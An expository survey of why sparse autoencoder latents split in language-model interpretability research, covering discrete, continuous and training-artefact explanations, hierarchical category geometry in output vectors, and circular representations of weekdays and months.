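# Hierarchical and curved concept geometry in language models as a source of feature splitting

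## What feature splitting is and three ways to explain it

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower units in a larger sparse autoencoder replace one unit in a smaller one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on the internal states of another model, usually a language model, to break those states into parts that a person can interpret. Each of its units, called latents, responds to some property of the text. One latent might respond to French and another to legal citations. If a small SAE has a latent for mathematical prose, a larger SAE trained on the same model may instead have several narrower latents, such as one for topology and another for machine learning.

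Researchers disagree about why features split. Language models may represent categories with subcategories, or concepts that lie along curves, and in either case a larger SAE shows more of the structure the model already has. Alternatively, SAE training may reward ever finer pieces regardless of what the model contains. The answer affects how far we can treat a list of latents as a list of the model's own concepts.

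### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. We can treat an activation as a vector, which is an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in this space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, link the idea's prominence to a regularity in older word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", which suggests that one direction represents gender. The evidence is mixed. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30%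 in a larger one. Results also depend on the choice of concept. In a model trained on moves of the board game Othello, a linear readout for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while a readout for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Circular arrangements of weekdays and months count against the strong version.

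Research in this field often uses cosine similarity and principal component analysis (PCA). Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. PCA finds the perpendicular axes along which a set of vectors varies most, and a few of these axes are often enough to describe the set approximately. For example, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, averaged the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku at each of 150 character positions in a line of text and found that six axes captured 95% of the variance among those averages.

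A space of 512 dimensions has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition is the representation of more features than a space has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that some feature directions must then overlap, so a readout of one feature also picks up others that are present at the same time. This interference is tolerable if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then seldom occur together. In the smallest case, two features lie on a single line and point in opposite directions. A readout that sets negative numbers to zero (ReLU) recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, but every purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

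### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is an attempt to undo superposition. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation x and computes a strength for each latent i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ, b and cᵢ are numbers that the SAE learns in training. Because of the ReLU, a latent's strength is zero or positive, so the latent is either off or on to some degree. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

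x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a unit vector, the latent's decoder direction. The number of latents, called the dictionary width, usually exceeds the number of activation dimensions because the aim is to find more features than dimensions.

Training lowers a loss with two terms, which Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write as

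‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows with the activity of the latents, and λ sets its weight. In the L1 variant, S is the sum of all the strengths. Fixing the length of the decoder directions prevents the SAE from halving the penalty, with the same reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling every direction. The L1 penalty is also known to reduce the strengths of latents that should be active. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) notes that TopK SAEs replace the penalty with direct control of sparsity. They keep the k strongest latents for each activation and set the rest to zero. Neither variant has a term for what the language model later computes from the activation.

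### The first report of splitting

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic named feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They studied a very small, one-layer language model whose main processing block has 512 neurons. They trained L1 dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072 on 8 billion activations of these neurons.

The clearest example from Bricken and colleagues is base64, a scheme for writing arbitrary computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In the dictionary of 512 latents, one latent fires on all base64 strings. In the dictionary of 4,096, three latents cover these strings. One fires mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. Both raise the probability of much the same next tokens, but the digit latent raises the probability of further digits far less. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to how software splits text into tokens. Two digits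 in a row would have formed a single token, so one digit token rarely follows another. The third latent fires on base64 that encodes ordinary text, which was not obvious until they noticed that it responds to "ICAgICAg", the base64 for six spaces. The dictionary of 16,384 has many more base64 latents.

In a sparse autoencoder with 512 latents, one latent for "the" in mathematical prose makes words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. With 16,384 latents, a machine-learning version favors "dataset" and "classifier", and an algebra version favors "quotient" and "subgroup". So at least some of these divisions match regularities in the text that are useful for prediction. The latents don't form a strict tree, though, because they both split and merge from one width to the next. The decoder directions of related latents lie at small angles to one another.

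Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of "true features" that an SAE of unlimited width would return. Many would form tight clusters, since features with similar effects on the model's output should produce similar activations. A narrow SAE would cover each cluster with fewer, less specific latents. If this is right, the choice of width doesn't matter much, and a narrow SAE is a usable summary of a wide one.

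They were less sure about their hundreds of latents for "the" in particular contexts. A model could hold "the" and "physics" as two separate features, and the L1 penalty might have fused them. But they pointed out that two separate features would only add predictions of what follows "the" to predictions of what occurs in physics. A dedicated feature for "the" in physics allows sharper predictions, so they thought it likely that the model has some such features. They also wondered whether the continued splitting comes from continuous "feature manifolds", some of which no finite list of directions would describe uniquely.

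### Three explanations

That discussion includes an early version of each current explanation. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, described two of these explanations together in a 2024 list of project ideas.

One explanation, which can be called the discrete account, is that the model has a finite family of closely related features that respond to similar inputs and have similar effects on the output. A single latent can represent the whole family with a modest loss of accuracy. A wider dictionary has enough latents to represent the features separately.

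On the continuous account, the model has a single feature whose value varies smoothly, and the SAE splits it across several latents because each latent has only one direction. The width of the dictionary determines the number of pieces. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), explained how such a feature fits with the linear representation hypothesis, which had combined the claim that every feature is one-dimensional with the claim that features add together and scale with their intensity. A feature manifold satisfies only the second claim. Each value of the concept has its own direction, and these directions form a continuous curve or surface. Olah's example of evidence for continuity is a model that places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday.

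The artefact account attributes feature splitting to the sparsity objective, which can produce pieces that the model does not use. Suppose "the" and "physics" are perpendicular features, both present with strength 1. Two separate latents reconstruct the activation with an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent that points along the diagonal reconstructs it equally well with a penalty of √2, about 1.41, and uses one active latent instead of two. A wide enough dictionary can therefore hold a latent for every common combination and none for the individual features. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a modified training objective, attributes splitting to the usual loss, which scores each activation separately and does not measure whether a feature gets the same latent across different inputs.

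Shi and colleagues describe a demonstration by Makelov and colleagues (2025) in which the data form two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so the true number of features is clearly two. A randomly built dictionary of 1,000 latents achieves a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two for every penalty weight up to about 7. The objective can therefore reward splitting even when the data have no finer structure. However, the clouds look nothing like language model activations, and the result doesn't show how much of the splitting in real dictionaries has this cause.

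More than one account can be true of the same latents. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) consider a feature that occupies several dimensions and a dictionary that already has one latent direction for each dimension. Those directions can reconstruct the feature exactly, yet adding more directions within the same subspace still lowers the L1 loss. In that case, the model does have a multi-dimensional feature, but the extra latents are produced by the sparse autoencoder method. Their result covers the L1 penalty and does not extend to TopK.

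### What the explanations predict

The three explanations predict different arrangements of decoder directions. If the features are discrete, the directions should form a tight cluster and each should have a fixed place, so a still wider dictionary or a second training run should find the same ones. If the feature is continuous, the directions should follow a curve in the order of the concept's values, the points where the dictionary divides the curve should be arbitrary, and neighbours should crowd together until their cosine similarity approaches 1. If the split latents are artefacts of the training objective, their directions should be sums of more basic ones. Such sums also form clusters: if "the", "physics" and "algebra" are perpendicular and equally strong, the latents for "the" in physics and "the" in algebra have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because they share a component. The clusters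 that Bricken and colleagues saw are therefore poor evidence for their conjecture in particular. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* gives another reason for caution. In any space arranged by meaning, a sentence about blue boats lies near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about boats. If SAE training works somewhat like clustering, it will find these groups whether or not the model uses them in its computation.

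A second source of evidence is which latents fire together. Under the discrete account, this depends on the text. Letters and digits can't both occur in the same base64 token, for instance, but other related features can occur together. A continuous feature should produce a more distinctive pattern, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two pure forms of it. Latents that each cover one stretch of a curve should mostly fire one at a time, whereas a small group that jointly spans the curve's subspace should fire together all along it. Where stretches overlap, neighbouring latents fire together. Gurnee and colleagues found ten latents for the number of characters since the last line break, and two of them were active for most character counts.

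The artefact account predicts that the narrow latents a broad latent splits into will hardly overlap. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as the case where the broad latent's inputs are roughly the union of the narrow latents' inputs, and the narrow latents share almost no inputs. They share so few because overlap would switch on many latents at once and raise the sparsity penalty. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives a similar pressure for categories. A general feature and a specific one that implies it cannot coexist in an optimal sparse dictionary, and either splitting or feature absorption (the general latent's failure to fire where a specific one has taken over) removes the conflict. A case in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, looks like this kind of artefact. Shi and colleagues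 report that a two-valued property, concerning the position of a name in a sentence, is spread over at least ten latents, which fire on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no evident meaning. Altering these latents one by one could show whether they play different roles in the model, but Shi and colleagues found no study that establishes this.

The discrete account implies that splitting eventually stops as dictionaries get wider. In an idealised case from Michaud and colleagues, a missing feature adds 1 to the loss whenever it occurs, a feature with its own latent adds only λ, and a second latent for the same feature doesn't reduce the loss further. The best dictionary of N latents then covers the N most frequent features, and any further latents go to rarer ones. But splitting may stop only in very wide dictionaries. Olah noted that an SAE with 13 million latents had some for neighbourhoods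 of San Francisco, while the Claude model under study could answer questions about the city's street intersections and small coffee shops. He inferred that the model had at least a hundred times as many features, probably more.

A continuous feature can stop splitting early if its intensity varies. When Michaud and colleagues trained L1 dictionaries on points on a circle, the loss kept falling as the latents grew narrower, and the gains ran out only after dozens of latents. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if the feature had an intensity, the gains stopped at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider this the more realistic setting. A discrete family can go on splitting past any dictionary width that researchers can train. Splitting that is an artefact has no limit in principle, since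 a decoder with one direction for every activation in the training data could reconstruct each of them with a single latent.

### Alternatives or a shared subspace

A reader of Apollo Research's list objected that the discrete and continuous accounts are not really different claims. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so every feature in a model is strictly discrete. But replacing those numbers with ideal real numbers would hardly change the model's behaviour, so every feature is also approximately continuous. "Discrete but very similar" and "continuous but approximated as discrete" might therefore describe the same thing.

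The objection has some support from practice. Gurnee and colleagues describe the character count both as a family of ten discrete features and as a single curve, and treat the two descriptions as dual. But as Apollo Research points out, the notable fact about weekdays is that they lie on a circle in the right order, and a list of seven similar features omits that order. A continuous feature also has a place for intermediate values such as midnight on Tuesday, which a family of seven separate features need not have.

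Another forum discussion produced a test that avoids the terms "discrete" and "continuous". When one latent splits into three, the three jointly span a subspace if activations commonly contain mixtures of them, much as red, green and blue span the space of colours. If they occur together no more often than unrelated latents do, they are alternatives within a category. The suggested trial case was weekdays, where one latent was predicted to become three that span a plane, and later seven, one for each day. Researchers already studying the question replied that a single weekday latent in a dictionary of 768 latents did split into latents for individual days in a dictionary of 49,152. They also found latents that fired on several days, which doesn't fit either part of the prediction neatly.

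The test is harder to interpret than to run because an L1 penalty discourages latents from firing together regardless of what the model contains. Latents that look like alternatives may therefore fire separately because of the penalty. Frequent mixtures are more informative because they occur despite the penalty.

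## Measured geometry of categories and subcategories

If feature splitting reveals categories with subcategories, a language model's own vectors should have that structure, and researchers should be able to measure it without training an SAE. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derived what the structure should look like and checked for it in two models. They studied a language model's last step, which turns an activation into next-token probabilities.

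### Why a category gets a vector with a length

To predict the next token, the model uses an activation λ(x) for the text x so far and a fixed output vector γ(y) for each token y in its vocabulary. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), so a token is likely if its output vector has a large dot product with the activation. Park and colleagues describe a category such as "animal" by its set of tokens. One category is a child of another if its set lies inside the other's. "Mammal" is a child of "animal" because every mammal word is an animal word.

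Adding a vector for "is an animal" to the activation should make animal words more likely. It should not affect concepts that can vary independently of animals, such as whether the text is in French or English, and it should not change the relative probabilities of different animals. If it made "dog" more likely relative to "cat", the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and "dog".

That last requirement determines the dot products. If ℓ is the animal vector and g(y) is the output vector of y in suitable coordinates, adding ℓ to the activation changes the log odds of "dog" against "cat" by ℓ · g(dog) − ℓ · g(cat). This change has to be zero, so ℓ has the same dot product with the output vectors of "dog", "cat" and, by the same argument, every other animal word. The output vectors of non-animal words all share a lower dot product with ℓ, and shifting the origin makes that value zero.

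The gap between the two values gives the animal vector ℓ a natural length. Park and colleagues choose this length so that ℓ · g(y) = ‖ℓ‖² for every animal word and 0 for every other word. The projection of every animal word onto the animal direction is then exactly ℓ. In a trained model, they expect these projections only to cluster closely around ℓ. The length matters because the rest of the argument subtracts one concept from another, and a direction alone doesn't determine how much to subtract.

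### The causal inner product

Angles between concepts are harder to define because the model's probabilities do not determine them. If we multiply every output vector by an invertible matrix A and every activation by the inverse transpose of A, the dot products between activations and output vectors stay the same, and so do the probabilities. But two output vectors that were perpendicular may no longer be. Whether two concepts are perpendicular therefore depends on the choice of coordinates.

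Park and colleagues choose coordinates in which concepts that can vary freely of one another, such as the language of a text and the sex of its subject, are perpendicular. The dot product in these coordinates is the causal inner product. They estimate it with a standard operation called whitening:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

This subtracts the average output vector and then rescales the space so that the vocabulary's vectors, taken together, vary equally in every direction.

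### A parent plus a perpendicular refinement

Let ℓₐ be the vector for "animal" and ℓₘ the vector for "mammal", and consider the difference ℓₘ − ℓₐ. Its dot product is ‖ℓₘ‖² − ‖ℓₐ‖² with mammal words, −‖ℓₐ‖² with other animal words and 0 with everything else. Adding the difference to an activation therefore raises the odds of mammals against other animals. It represents the choice "mammal rather than some other animal", which is a choice among animals, and the animal vector must not affect such choices. In the causal inner product this means

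ℓₐ · (ℓₘ − ℓₐ) = 0

The mammal vector is the animal vector plus a perpendicular refinement. The dog vector adds another refinement, perpendicular to the previous one. The vectors for siblings such as "bird" and "mammal" are similar because both include the animal vector. A wide SAE with a latent for each sibling would therefore have a cluster of decoder directions, much like the cluster that a shared "the" component produces.

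For a set of alternatives such as mammal, bird and fish, Park and colleagues consider the shape whose corners are the tips of the alternatives' vectors. This shape is a triangle for three alternatives and a tetrahedron for four. The parent category's vector is perpendicular to all of the shape's edges.

### Tests on WordNet

Park and colleagues took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They kept categories with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small Google model with 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, which left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. They repeated the noun tests on Meta's LLaMA-3-8B and got largely the same results.

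They first tested whether categories have vectors. For each category, they used 70% of its words to find a direction along which those words lie close together and far from the rest of the vocabulary. They then projected the other 30% onto that direction. On a scale where the tip of the vector is 1, the held-out words landed near 1 for most categories, and random words landed near 0. As a baseline, they shuffled the output vectors among the tokens, so each category kept its word list but the vectors no longer matched the words. The held-out words then landed near 0.

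To test whether refinements are perpendicular to their parent categories, Park and colleagues computed the cosine between each parent vector and the corresponding child-minus-parent vector. The cosine was close to 0 throughout the hierarchy, but far from 0 when a randomly chosen category replaced the parent. With the full word lists, however, shuffled vectors gave cosines as close to 0 as the real ones did. The cosines differed only when they estimated each category from its own random 70% of words. The real vectors' cosines then stayed near 0, while those of the shuffled vectors moved to around −0.2.

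They also calculated the effect of adding the vector for "animal rather than plant" to an activation. On average, the log odds of animal words against plant words rose by 5.1, while the log odds of reptile words against mammal words changed by only −0.06. The second figure had a standard deviation of 1.2, so many individual pairs did shift. The calculation does not measure which activations the model produces, because the change in log odds at the last step is just a dot product between the added vector and the word vectors, whatever the text.

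### The objection that almost everything is perpendicular

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that whitening and high dimension produce the same geometry for any categories. Their example is an invented hierarchy of meaningless categories. The vocabulary has six tokens, a to f, in a six-dimensional space, and whitening has made their vectors perpendicular and of length 1. Tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and d, e and f are "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip".

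By Park and colleagues' rule for lengths, the blegg vector is the average (a + b + c)/3. Its dot product with each of a, b and c is 1/3, which is also its squared length. The lant vector is simply a. Then

ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

and the nonsense hierarchy passes the test perfectly. The blegg vector is also perpendicular to the difference between "lant" and "nant". (Golechha and colleagues write the blegg vector as the sum a + b + c. With the sum, the first product would be 1 − 3 = −2, so the example needs the average.)

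Gemma-2B has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all its word vectors exactly perpendicular. But random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two of them averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d in d dimensions, or about 0.022 for d = 2,048. Golechha and colleagues conclude that invented hierarchies should still pass approximately, and that a small cosine means little unless it is clearly below this level.

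They supported this with three controls, using Park and colleagues' code. The first used emotion words sorted under joy, sadness, anger and other headings. Words for joy, such as "mirth" and "bliss", spread around zero on the sadness axis, although one might expect opposites to have negative values. The second used five categories of about a hundred unrelated words each, with "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine" in the same category, and produced the same plots and solids as the animals. For the third, they replaced Gemma's output vectors with a random, untrained matrix, and the geometry still appeared.

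Golechha and colleagues also criticise the definition of the causal inner product because it requires independent concepts to be perpendicular but does not limit what else may be. An inner product that made every pair of different vectors perpendicular would therefore qualify. They add a practical worry that if joy and sadness are perpendicular, moving an activation away from sadness does not move it towards joy.

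### Which results survive

The solids are not evidence, because a handful of independent vectors in 2,048 dimensions always form the corners of a triangle, a tetrahedron or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and another random vector almost never falls inside. Park, the first author, replied that the contribution was defining vectors with lengths, from which the solids follow. He added that words should also concentrate at the corners, but acknowledged that in practice the words are somewhat dispersed.

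The two-dimensional plots of animals and mammals are weak evidence too. A reader commenting on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* noted that the mammal words are used to calculate both axes, so they would appear in the upper right regardless of what the model had learned. The plots of nonsense categories have the same problem, so they can't show that those categories pass a meaningful test.

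The emotion control is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks. According to Park, the plot did not include an estimate of a joy vector. When he computed one from the same word lists, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22, about ten times the chance level. The cosine between "sadness" and "sadness minus joy" was 0.68, but it should be 0 for a parent and child. So joy and sadness are neither perpendicular nor related as parent and child. The theory predicts a positive cosine for two children of "emotion".

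High dimension alone would not make the refinements perpendicular. If two vectors are unrelated, perpendicular and equally long, subtracting one from the other leaves a vector that points partly away from the one subtracted, and the test gives −0.71. The blegg example passes the test because the lant's only word is also one of the blegg's words. Park and colleagues derive the same effect for lists of any size. If the word vectors are perpendicular, subtracting a list's average from the average of any part of the list leaves a vector perpendicular to the list's average. The comparison with random parents therefore rules out high dimension as a full explanation, but not the combination of high dimension and nested word lists.

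The independent 70% samples address that combination. For a parent category of 100 words with perpendicular vectors and a child category containing 50 of those words, separate 70% samples give an expected cosine of about −0.24, because the child's sample contains words that the parent's sample lacks. This is close to what Park and colleagues found with shuffled vectors. With Gemma's real vectors, the cosine stays near 0 because animal words share a component that any large sample of them recovers.

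I would therefore keep two findings besides the 70% test.

Held-out words lie near the tip of their category's vector, but shuffled words do not. Sibling categories such as birds and mammals have similar vectors, and shuffling removes this similarity too. Parent and child categories stay partly similar after shuffling because their word lists overlap. Together with the 70% test, these results are good evidence that the output vectors of related words share components in a way that follows the hierarchy. They are weaker evidence for exact right angles, because the measured angles are only approximately right angles and, as Park and colleagues found, this pattern disappears without whitening.

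### Word co-occurrence as the source of the tree

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, propose a simpler origin for this structure. They start from word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector based on which words appear near it in text. For words i and j, let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be their frequencies and Pᵢⱼ the probability that they occur close together. The method depends on the table

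Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

which is positive if two words occur together more often than chance. The word vectors come from the leading eigenvectors of this table. An eigenvector here is a list of weights, one per word, and corresponds to one of the axes that PCA finds. Its eigenvalue measures how much the words vary along that axis.

Nava and Wyart assume that M depends only on how many steps apart two words are in WordNet, and that it falls as the distance grows. Real text fits this on average, with M declining roughly exponentially with distance. For example, "tree" occurs with "plant" more often than with "organism".

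The eigenvectors follow from the tree's symmetry. When every category has two children, swapping the branches below any category leaves all distances unchanged, so the eigenvectors can be of two kinds. Some give equal weight to all words at the same level. Each of the others belongs to one branching point, with positive weights on one side, negative weights on the other and zero everywhere else. Nava and Wyart prove that the leading eigenvalue for a branching point is at least as large for a tall subtree as for a short one, so broad distinctions come before narrow ones.

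Their fitted curve for organisms, M = 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × distance), illustrates this order in a tree of seven words: organism, plant, animal, flower, tree, bird and fish. The largest eigenvalue, about 3.47, belongs to an axis on which all seven words have the same sign. The next, about 2.71, belongs to an axis that separates plants from animals. The next two axes, which separate flower from tree and bird from fish, both have an eigenvalue of about 1.80. Because these eigenvalues are equal, any two perpendicular combinations of these axes are equally valid, so the co-occurrence table doesn't determine a unique "bird against fish" direction.

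Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on 15-word trees sampled from WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each root word. They compared the space spanned by the leading axes of the real vectors with the space that the fitted curve predicts. In word2vec, the two spaces matched much better than they did with shuffled words, for trees of organisms, cognitive terms and many other kinds of words. The same was true of Gemma 2B's output vectors, with or without whitening, so Golechha and colleagues' main objection is weaker against this result than against the right angles.

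They then ran Park and colleagues' 70% test on vectors built from the fitted curve alone. The cosines between parents and refinements clustered near 0, as in Gemma, and replacing the parent with a random one moved them well away from 0. They were not exactly 0, even though these vectors contain no noise. Text in which related words occur together is therefore enough to produce approximate right angles, even if the model doesn't keep "animal" separate from the choice among animals.

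Nava and Wyart infer that the geometry may be useful to a model but does not exist because of its usefulness. That it may be useful is compatible with Park and colleagues, since a structure that comes from word statistics can still shape a model's predictions. Nava and Wyart's claim about why the geometry exists goes further than their evidence. Their theory covers word2vec, and for Gemma they measured a similar geometry but did not explain how a language model's training produces it. They also left out words with several meanings, which a language model has to tell apart from context.

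Under either origin, there is real structure for a wider dictionary to split features along. Park and colleagues warn that the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" point in similar directions, which is a problem for an SAE meant to represent them as separate features. They suggest representing the parent and its refinements instead, as hierarchical SAEs later did. But in the co-occurrence account, the tree has no final level and finer distinctions explain less of the variance, so the account gives no reason to expect a fixed list of features at its bottom.

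### Names and places in the middle of a model

Both studies of word vectors examine single tokens at the output. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) looked for hierarchies inside the model and included names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". Their method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding, uses chains such as Tokyo, Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia.

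The method starts with a prompt such as "Tokyo is part of" and records the activation for "Tokyo" at an earlier layer and the activation for "Japan" at a later one. Sakata and colleagues measure how small changes in the first would change the second and average these rates over many examples. The result is a matrix W and an offset b such that

parent activation ≈ W × child activation + b

An approximate inverse of W maps parent activations back to the child's layer. Averaging the results for all the places whose parent is Japan gives one direction for "part of Japan". Sakata and colleagues predict the parent of a new place by choosing the direction whose dot product with the place's activation is largest.

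They applied this to locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics in four models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Training and test examples came from different branches. For locations, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. They kept only facts that the models got right in a multiple-choice test.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the right parent in 75% of cases, compared with 55% for a standard linear classifier and 40% for averages of the children's activations. Shuffling the correct answers reduced accuracy to below 2% in all four models. To steer the models, Sakata and colleagues subtracted the true parent's direction from the child's activation at every layer and added another parent's direction, for example replacing France with Germany for "Paris". The new parent became more probable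 than the old one in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random changes of the same size. This criterion is fairly lenient, since the new parent ranked first among all the answer choices in only 31% of cases.

The steering results also show that a readable hierarchy can have little influence on the output. For research topics, accuracy ranged from 53% to 69% across the four models, but steering worked in at most 19% of cases. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, accuracy was 80%, but steering worked in only 12% of cases. Directions from one domain could often identify parents in another, but they were much worse at changing the model's answers there. The directions that affect predictions therefore seem to differ between domains, such as places and people.

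In a more demanding experiment, Sakata and colleagues changed only the direct parent and then tested higher ancestors. After they moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, Llama 3.1 8B also preferred Northern Africa to Western Asia, and Africa to Asia. Across all such edits that moved a location to another continent, the country changed as intended in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. When an ancestor should have stayed the same, it did so in 85% of cases. If each edit changed the country first and then passed up the tree, the country should have had the highest success rate, but it had the lowest. Sakata and colleagues therefore claim that the effects are consistent with the hierarchy on average, but not that changes propagate through it step by step.

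These experiments show that activations in a model's middle layers contain information about parent concepts and that some of this information affects the model's answers. They don't test whether a child's activation is its parent's vector plus a perpendicular refinement.

### From output vectors to the activations that SAEs see

Researchers usually train SAEs on activations from middle layers, so the geometry of output vectors may not carry over. Park and colleagues note that their whitening method works only for the final layer, and they leave the geometry of the inner layers open. An SAE also measures its reconstruction error in ordinary distances, without whitening, and the right angles disappeared in ordinary coordinates. The coarse-to-fine axes, which Nava and Wyart found with and without whitening, are more likely than the right angles to affect an SAE.

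Unlike a token's output vector, which is fixed, the activation for a word depends on the text before it. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) placed about a thousand words in a neutral prompt and then in prompts about each word's category, sensory properties, typical situations and other aspects. It measured how far and in which direction each word's activation moved, at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through models from six families. No common shift accounted for the movement, and the most important axis explained only 7–15% of its variance. Abstract words varied more in direction than concrete ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less.

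A word such as "dog" is therefore represented by a structured cloud of points in the middle layers. A wider SAE could split a dog latent by breed, in line with the WordNet tree, or by the kind of sentence the word appears in.

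## Measured geometry of days, months, numbers and other continuous concepts

Unlike a tree of categories, a continuous concept such as the time of year has no branching points where a wider dictionary can divide a latent. To tell whether models store such a concept as one feature, we need a definition of a single multidimensional feature.

### Irreducible features

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as a function that assigns a vector to every input on which it is active. A two-dimensional feature may be two simpler ones combined. To check, they allow any rotation and shift of its coordinates, then look for a way to divide them into two groups, a and b. The feature is reducible if either of two conditions holds.

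- It is separable if a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Their example is latitude and longitude. Place names have both, but neither is supposed to reveal the other.
- It is a mixture if the inputs fall into two sets that don't overlap, and b is constant on one of them. That set then needs fewer dimensions than the whole feature.

An irreducible feature meets neither condition in any coordinates.

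A one-hot feature for dog breeds gives each breed its own axis. A text about a poodle has a nonzero value on the poodle axis and zero on the others, so the feature is a mixture. If a wider SAE replaces a general dog latent with latents for poodles and beagles, the splitting decomposes the feature into parts that the model already represents separately.

Now suppose that the model spreads weekdays evenly around a ring. Locating a point takes both coordinates, which are not independent because their squares add up to a constant. In this case, feature splitting fragments the ring. A Monday latent covers an arc whose ends depend on the dictionary, and it does not encode that Tuesday comes next.

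Real activations never fit these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure degrees. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

Mutual information is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, so a separable feature scores zero. The mixture index is the largest share of points that a thin band can contain:

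M(f) = max P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] )

Here v determines the direction of the band, c its position and ε its width, which Engels and colleagues set to 0.1 in their tests. In a mixture, many points lie on one line, so a band along that line contains them. An irreducible feature should therefore have a high S and a low M. On synthetic data, M was 0.64 for a mixture and 0.18 for an irreducible feature.

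### Finding rings among split latents

Engels and colleagues relied on feature splitting to search for such features. If the sparsity penalty makes an SAE cover a ring with many latents instead of two that span its plane, those latents should form a cluster. The team therefore grouped decoder directions by cosine similarity. For each group, they switched off all latents outside the group, rebuilt the activations and inspected the result with PCA.

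In GPT-2 small, the groups for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a loop in the right order. Mistral 7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, also had rings of weekdays and months. In a ranking of 1,000 GPT-2 groups by the product of S and 1 − M, weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th, although months fell to 105th when the two scores were combined in another way.

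The weekday group had a separability index of 0.951 bits and a mixture index of 0.475. The mixture index is weaker evidence than the plot. A perfect ring scores about 0.22, because a band along its edge contains a fairly long arc, and seven equally common points at the corners of a heptagon score 2/7, or 0.29. So the weekday activations are more concentrated than either ideal shape, and the index barely distinguishes a continuous ring from seven separate points. The case for irreducibility depends on the comparison with typical groups, which scored worse on both measures.

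The rings usually appear on the second and third PCA axes. The first axis measures intensity, which sets the ring's radius, so the whole shape is closer to a cone. Michaud and colleagues found that a varying radius can make feature splitting stop early.

The search finds rings by collecting split latents and rebuilding activations from those latents alone, so its plots are not independent evidence about why latents split. It would also miss a curved feature that an SAE covers with a few dissimilar latents, so it can't show how common curved features are. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable groups, and they don't know whether that is because few exist.

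### Weekday and month arithmetic

Their arithmetic experiments do not need an SAE. They gave models 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", each with a different combination of day and duration, and 144 similar prompts about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 weekday prompts and 125 month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. In both models, the raw activations for the day or month token formed a circle on the top two PCA axes at many layers.

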